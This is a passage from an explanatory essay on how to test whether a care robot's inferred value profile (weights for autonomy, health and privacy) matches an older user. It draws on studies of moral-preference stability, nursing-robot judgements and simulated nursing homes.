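*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) is closer to elder care. It uses a dilemma about whether to lie to a mother with late-stage dementia to spare her distress. But it tests whether a model's moral judgements are consistent with one another, and consistent judgements can still differ from those of the mother or her family. *What Should a Robot Do?*, by Rogers, Webber and colleagues, compares models' judgements with people's on whether a robot should deceive someone. The judgements matched in high-risk scenarios, where both favoured safety. This match is less reassuring for the armchair case, where the risk is usually low and the difficulty is knowing when to leave someone alone.

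For now, a language model seems better suited to proposing actions than to making the final decision. Calinescu and colleagues run their rules as guardrails, separate from the software that plans the robot's actions, and the same arrangement could work with a language model as the planner. If a woman on the floor says she is fine but sounds confused, the model might detect the confusion and suggest calling her daughter. If she says nothing, the rule would require a call for help, whatever the model suggested.

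## Testing whether the inferred values are right

A robot can infer Karl's weights from his answers, but someone has to check that the weights describe him. The check involves four separate questions, because a profile can do well on one and badly on another. For example, Karl might choose "wait" every time he reads the armchair scenario but want help on an afternoon when he feels faint.

| Question | Test |
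|---|---|
| Does he answer the same way again? | Repeat some scenarios days later and count the changes |
| Do his answers predict new ones? | Fit the profile to some answers and predict the rest |
| Do they match what he wants when the situation is real? | Ask him about actual afternoons |
| Would he endorse the profile on reflection? | Explain what it implies and ask for his reasons |

### Whether people give the same answer twice

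Much of the evidence on repeated answers comes from studies about who should get a donated kidney. The larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they chose between pairs of fictional patients 60 times. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a different layout to make them harder to recognise.

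For three of these pairs, nearly all participants favoured the same patient, and they gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. For the other three, participants disagreed and gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

Two answers from the same person will differ more often than these figures suggest. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and each occasion is independent, two of her answers will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. A robot that asks her about such a case only once has a 14% chance of recording an answer she doesn't usually give.

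Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people, who completed at least three of five sessions about two days apart. These participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more often when some features favored one patient and others favored the other. Another 1,006 people started the study without completing three valid sessions. If those people were less consistent, the true rates are higher.

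The results are similar for other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others, then asked again six to eight days later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed. Most changes were small, but 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between favouring the sacrifice and opposing it.

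In the kidney studies, people changed their answers most often when their own weights rated the two patients nearly equal. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because they spent longer on the answers that differed from their usual choice. The logistic rule for inferring weights also predicts more changes when the options are close. With the moderate weights, Vera should choose waiting in the armchair scenario only 73% of the time, so an occasional change is no evidence against her profile. A change of mind about a clear case, such as whether to call for help when she is unconscious, would be more worrying.

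Unfortunately, close calls also reveal the most about a person's weights. The software therefore needs to present each one several times, while once or twice is enough for clear cases.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* also compared statistical models fitted to each person's answers. Two models of the same person, fitted to different sessions, made the same prediction for 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people did so for 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each model of the same person used a single session, while the models of different people used all their sessions and so contained less noise. Even models fitted to perfectly consistent artificial answers matched only 89% of the time, so over half of the apparent change within a person may come from having too few answers.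 This problem would be worse for a care robot that had only twenty answers to learn from.

The percentages probably don't carry over to care. The kidney participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and only about one in six of those Keswani and colleagues recruited was over 50. An older woman answering about her own armchair can draw on long habit, which might make her answers more consistent. But pain, a bad night or a recent fall could change her answer from one day to the next. The tendency to waver on close decisions is more likely to carry over, since nothing about it is specific to kidneys.

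The test is harder to run in care settings. A repeated kidney scenario is easy to hide among 60 others, but someone who has answered twenty questions about her own home will remember what she said and may repeat it to seem consistent. The studies also lasted two weeks at most, while a profile might guide a robot for years.

### Predicting answers the software has not seen

Suppose Vera answers 25 scenarios. The software uses 20 of them to estimate her weights and holds back the other five. It gets the moderate weights (0.5 for autonomy, 0.3 for health and 0.2 for privacy) and a β of 5. It then predicts whether she wanted the robot to act in each of the other five, where doing nothing is worth 0.

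| Situation and action | Effect of acting | Total | Predicted chance she wants it | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty minutes in the bathroom: ask through the door | Health +3, autonomy −1, privacy −1 | +0.2 | 73% | No |
| Skipped lunch: tell her daughter | Health +1, autonomy −1, privacy −1 | −0.4 | 12% | No |
| A week of bad sleep: send the record to the clinic | Health +1, privacy −2 | −0.1 | 38% | No |
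| Heart tablet due during a nap: wake her | Health +2, autonomy −1 | +0.1 | 62% | Yes |
| Slumped and silent: call for help | Health +3, autonomy −1 | +0.4 | 88% | Yes |

The profile correctly predicts four of Vera's five answers, missing only the one in the bathroom scenario. This is about as good as anyone could expect. Even with exactly the right weights, the profile would average 75% on these five scenarios, because Vera would sometimes give the less likely answer.

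But four out of five is also weak evidence. Coin tosses would do at least as well 19% of the time. The crude rule "act if the health score is 2 or more" ignores Vera's weights, yet it also gets four right and misses the same scenario. A profile that only ties with such a rule doesn't meet the burden of proof that van Wynsberghe and Robbins set.

Holding back more scenarios would make the test more reliable. With 20 held back, coin flips would predict 16 or more correctly less than 1% of the time, but Vera would have to answer 40 scenarios in all. To avoid the extra questions, the software could fit the profile to all her answers except one, predict that one, and repeat this for each answer.

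To imitate an unforeseen situation, a good test would train the software without any bathroom scenarios and then have it predict the answers to those. The results should list needless interruptions and missed emergencies separately, because a simple success rate counts them as equally bad.

Keswani and colleagues ran a test of this kind on kidney choices, training a model on 80% of each person's answers and predicting the other 20%. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people who wavered most than for the steadiest. A language model trained on everybody's answers made more errors in every group than models fitted to individuals, which supports giving each user a separate profile. But the participants had each answered about 180 questions or more, and the held-back pairs were new combinations of the same eight features. For the least steady people, predictions also usually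 got worse as they answered more questions after the training session, so a robot would have to renew some users' profiles more often than others'.

### Who acts, and whom it affects

Held-back scenarios can't expose a fault that all the scenarios share, such as their point of view. Misselhorn treats it as an open empirical question whether people judge differently when a scenario involves them personally, and adds that if they do, it is debatable whether their answers still count as moral evaluations. That debate hardly matters for a robot with one user, which needs to learn how she wants it to treat her, whether or not her wishes count as moral evaluations. It does matter for research, because participants in the kidney studies and readers of Draper and Sorell's stories were all asked about someone else. Vera could answer the armchair scenario once about herself and once about the woman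 next door. If her answers differed, the robot should use the one about herself.

People also judge the same act differently depending on who performs it. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues described a patient in 2035 who refuses medication. A doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, but the nurse has reason to think it isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse is either a woman called Lena or a robot called Lena-Med, and either forces the medication on the patient or respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the decision on ten items, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 7.

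| Participants | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored for forcing medication |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | The nurse was competent or incompetent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| 267 library visitors | The patient lived or died | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died |
| 500 people online | The doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 |

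The last figure looks too large. Judging by the accompanying test statistic, it is probably the sum of the gaps under the human doctor and the AI doctor, which would make each gap about 0.7.

When the nurse respected the refusal, participants generally rated the robot nurse no worse than the human nurse. This remained true when the researchers changed the robot's competence, the patient's fate and the source of the order, so the result is fairly solid for this story. But the average ages in the four experiments ranged from 29 to 42, so they mostly show how younger people judge a robot nurse.

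Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, for whom nursing robots and the loss of autonomy are more pressing. The residents heard the version in which the robot forces the medication. The most common reactions were aversion and fear, and many residents were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought a human would be worse because she would knowingly violate the patient's wishes. Others said a human could at least ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient.

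A profile should therefore not rest on questions about what "a carer" should do, because someone who would let a nurse insist may not let a robot do so. But forced medication is an extreme case, and these experiments don't show whether people also mind a third reminder more when it comes from a robot.

The difference between humans and machines extends beyond force to end-of-life care. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* describes a study in Finland, Czechia and Great Britain in which participants were less accepting of decisions about people in a coma when AI and robots made them than when doctors made the same decisions.

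Who owns the robot can also affect people's answers. Robohub asked readers whether a care robot should bring junk food to Jack, a stroke patient whose doctor has put him on a healthy diet. Among 325 responses to this case and a similar one about alcohol, opinions depended significantly on who owned the robot. If a scenario leaves out the owner, readers may each assume a different one. When an insurer provides an older person's robot, the scenario shown to that person should include this fact.

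### When the situation is real

Karl sits at a screen and imagines a quiet afternoon by the radio. On a real afternoon he may be dizzy, bored, lonely or expecting a visitor, and any of these could change what he wants.

Researchers could test this by running Karl's profile without letting it control the robot. For a few weeks, the robot would follow a simple fixed rule in emergencies and, the rest of the time, record what it would have done under the profile. Each evening it would ask him about two or three moments from the day, for example whether he would have liked it to speak to him at four o'clock. They could then compare his answers with the profile and with a cautious default.

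The robot would have to ask about moments when the profile recommended waiting, as well as those when it recommended acting. Misselhorn's design lets users tell the robot that a decision was wrong, but they can only complain about decisions they notice. Karl notices when a robot interrupts him, but he is unlikely to notice when it considers coming over and stays away.

Hindsight can also distort people's judgments. In one experiment by Laakasuo and colleagues, the patient in the story was either unchanged the next day or dead from a sudden illness. Nothing linked the death to the nurse's decision, but participants rated the decision lower when the patient died. University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* adds that they held the human nurse more responsible for the death than the robot. Karl may likewise approve of an interruption if he was ill, and resent the same interruption if he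 was only dozing. It would be better to ask him about the policy: "On ten afternoons like this one, you would probably be fine on nine. Should I speak to you?"

This kind of test works for common events, such as naps and missed tablets, but it is of little use for strokes, because twenty participants would probably have none in a month. The robot's most important decision would still depend on answers about imagined situations.

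### Whether the person would endorse the profile

Most people couldn't say whether 0.7 is the right weight for their autonomy, but they can judge what the robot would do with that weight. Vera's lopsided weights, for instance, would make the robot wait when she shows signs of a stroke. If the robot explained this to her plainly, she might reject it at once, and the software would learn more from her objection than from several new scenarios.

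She might also agree with anything the robot showed her. A stricter test would use a second, false profile. The robot would pick ten situations in which the two profiles lead to different decisions and ask her which decision she preferred, without revealing which came from her own answers. If she picked her own profile's decision only about half the time, her earlier agreement would be weak evidence that the profile was right.

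Explaining a choice can change it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, some interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature of a kidney patient mattered as they gave their reasons. Two changed their minds about the number of dependents. Another came to treat a patient's expected working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Several said they needed more information, which might have changed their judgement.

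The stability test counts such changes against a person, but they may be improvements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong distinguish a change made for a reason, which philosophers often welcome, from an arbitrary one, which makes both answers less trustworthy. A record of choices doesn't show which kind of change occurred, so the robot has to ask the person why their answers changed. For example, some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their early answers are the better guide if they were getting tired, but the later ones are better if practice had made their priorities clearer.

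A profile can be consistent and predict a person's choices well without matching her own account of her values. At the end of their study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced them and compared the replies with the weights inferred from their choices. The gap was largest among people who answered most consistently, probably because they relied on a few features but said that many mattered. The differences between groups were only borderline significant and did not appear when participants ranked the features instead.

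If Vera says that privacy matters a great deal to her but has given it up in every scenario, either her statement or her choices could be misleading. She may have misread the scenarios, or she may like to think of herself as a private person. Someone could show her two of those scenarios again and ask what she had in mind.

Reflection also can't correct low expectations. In the Finnish interviews, a few of the residents who needed the most care were less disturbed by forced medication and supposed they would get used to anything. Such residents might sincerely endorse a profile that gave their autonomy very little weight. Their views could be adaptive preferences, and detecting these takes a conversation about why someone expects so little.

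### Agreement with whom

If software detects a tumour in a scan, a biopsy can show whether it was right. Engineers call such a reference answer the ground truth. Nobody has one for how much Karl's privacy should count against his health, so a test can only compare the robot's decisions with somebody's judgement. The result depends greatly on whose judgement is used.

- **Ethicists.** The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test uses this standard. A robot that followed their medication principle could meet it and still report Karl's carefully considered refusal to a nurse.
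- **The majority.** A robot that called for help whenever Louis fell would satisfy the prevailing view in Draper and Sorell's groups but fail Louis.
- **The user.** A robot that never reported Louis's falls would do exactly what he asked, and most of the people in those groups would think it had failed him.

Averages can hide how badly the majority's answer suits individuals. For one pair of patients in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 53% of the choices favoured one patient and 47% the other. Individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, so most had a fairly settled view, and the near-even split came mainly from disagreement between them rather than indecision. A robot that followed the majority would go against the settled view of nearly half of them.

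Anyone who publishes a success rate for a care robot should say who supplied the right answers. Even an ethicist's approval is ambiguous, because the two ethicists who rated Ramanayake and Nallur's robots judged each robot in light of its own settings.

Each standard suits a different purpose. Majority opinion is a reasonable source of default settings for a robot that knows nothing yet about its user. Ethicists can help set limits that no profile may cross, and can point out when a user seems to expect too little. Within those limits, decisions that mainly affect Karl should match what Karl wants, even when most people and every ethicist would choose differently for themselves.

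### Testing in a simulated nursing home

Testing with real residents is slow, and a badly configured robot could hurt someone. Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Assisted Ethics?*, propose simulating the care environment first. Their concept combines models of how people behave, statements about values from interviews, and displays that show what changes when someone alters a setting. They are particularly concerned with dementia care, where many people can't easily say what they want. They cite a review which found that researchers often assess assistive devices for people with dementia only once a prototype exists, by testing its usability, safety or acceptance in care settings. Such trials show whether people will accept a device, but people may accept one that doesn't weigh privacy and safety as they would. Schicktanz and colleagues do not expect simulation to replace ethical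 reflection.

*Ethical Compliance Quantification*, by Shaukat, Põder and two colleagues at the University of Rostock, demonstrates a version of this. It simulates a nursing home in which residents with dementia sometimes lose their way. Each wears a smart watch that tries to direct them. After a set number of failed attempts, from zero to five, the watch calls a nurse. The software runs the simulation many times and scores the watch's actions on autonomy and safety. The researchers avoided real trials because of the cost and because they considered experiments on patients ethically questionable.

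They defined each value in two ways, and the results show how much depends on the definition.

| Value | What counts as a violation | Effect of letting the watch try more often |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, version 1 | The share of time a nurse spends guiding the resident | Fewer violations |
| Autonomy, version 2 | The number of times the watch steps in or a nurse guides the resident | More violations |
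| Safety, version 1 | The number of times a disoriented resident gets no help | More violations |
| Safety, version 2 | The average time a resident takes to regain her bearings | Fewer violations |

For example, suppose a resident gets lost twice in a ten-hour day. If the watch calls a nurse at once, and a nurse guides her for 15 minutes each time, she spends 5% of the day under guidance, with two interventions. If the watch can make up to three attempts of its own before calling a nurse, it might succeed on its second attempt in the morning, then fail three times in the afternoon and call a nurse. She then spends 2.5% of the day under guidance, but with six interventions. Her loss of autonomy is therefore half as large under version 1, which measures time under guidance, but three times as large under version 2, which counts interventions.

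More runs of the simulation won't show which version is right. That depends on whether a resident would rather put up with a nurse's arm for a quarter of an hour or a watch that keeps buzzing, and only residents can tell the researchers that. Shaukat and colleagues say their main result is the method rather than the particular scores or definitions.

Simulated residents also have only the reactions that someone gave them. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot's software to help a simulated person with dementia through tasks such as shopping. This person may be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. The researchers set the probabilities of moving in and out of these states, guided by clinical observations, and the language model GPT-4o turned the states into speech and behaviour.

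In this model, a direct instruction reduces the chance that the simulated woman stays confused to 5% and has no direct effect on her anger. Many real people resent being told what to do by a machine, but the robot could never learn this from her. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the model covers general situations and leaves out the variety among people with dementia. GPT-4o also interprets her behaviour for the robot. This is probably easier than reading a real person's face, because GPT-4o wrote the description it interprets.

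Simulation can still show what a setting leads to, such as how many times a night the watch would call a nurse. It can also show where two reasonable definitions of a value favour different settings. Researchers could then ask residents about those cases, since residents tire quickly and shouldn't have to answer questions that a computer can settle.
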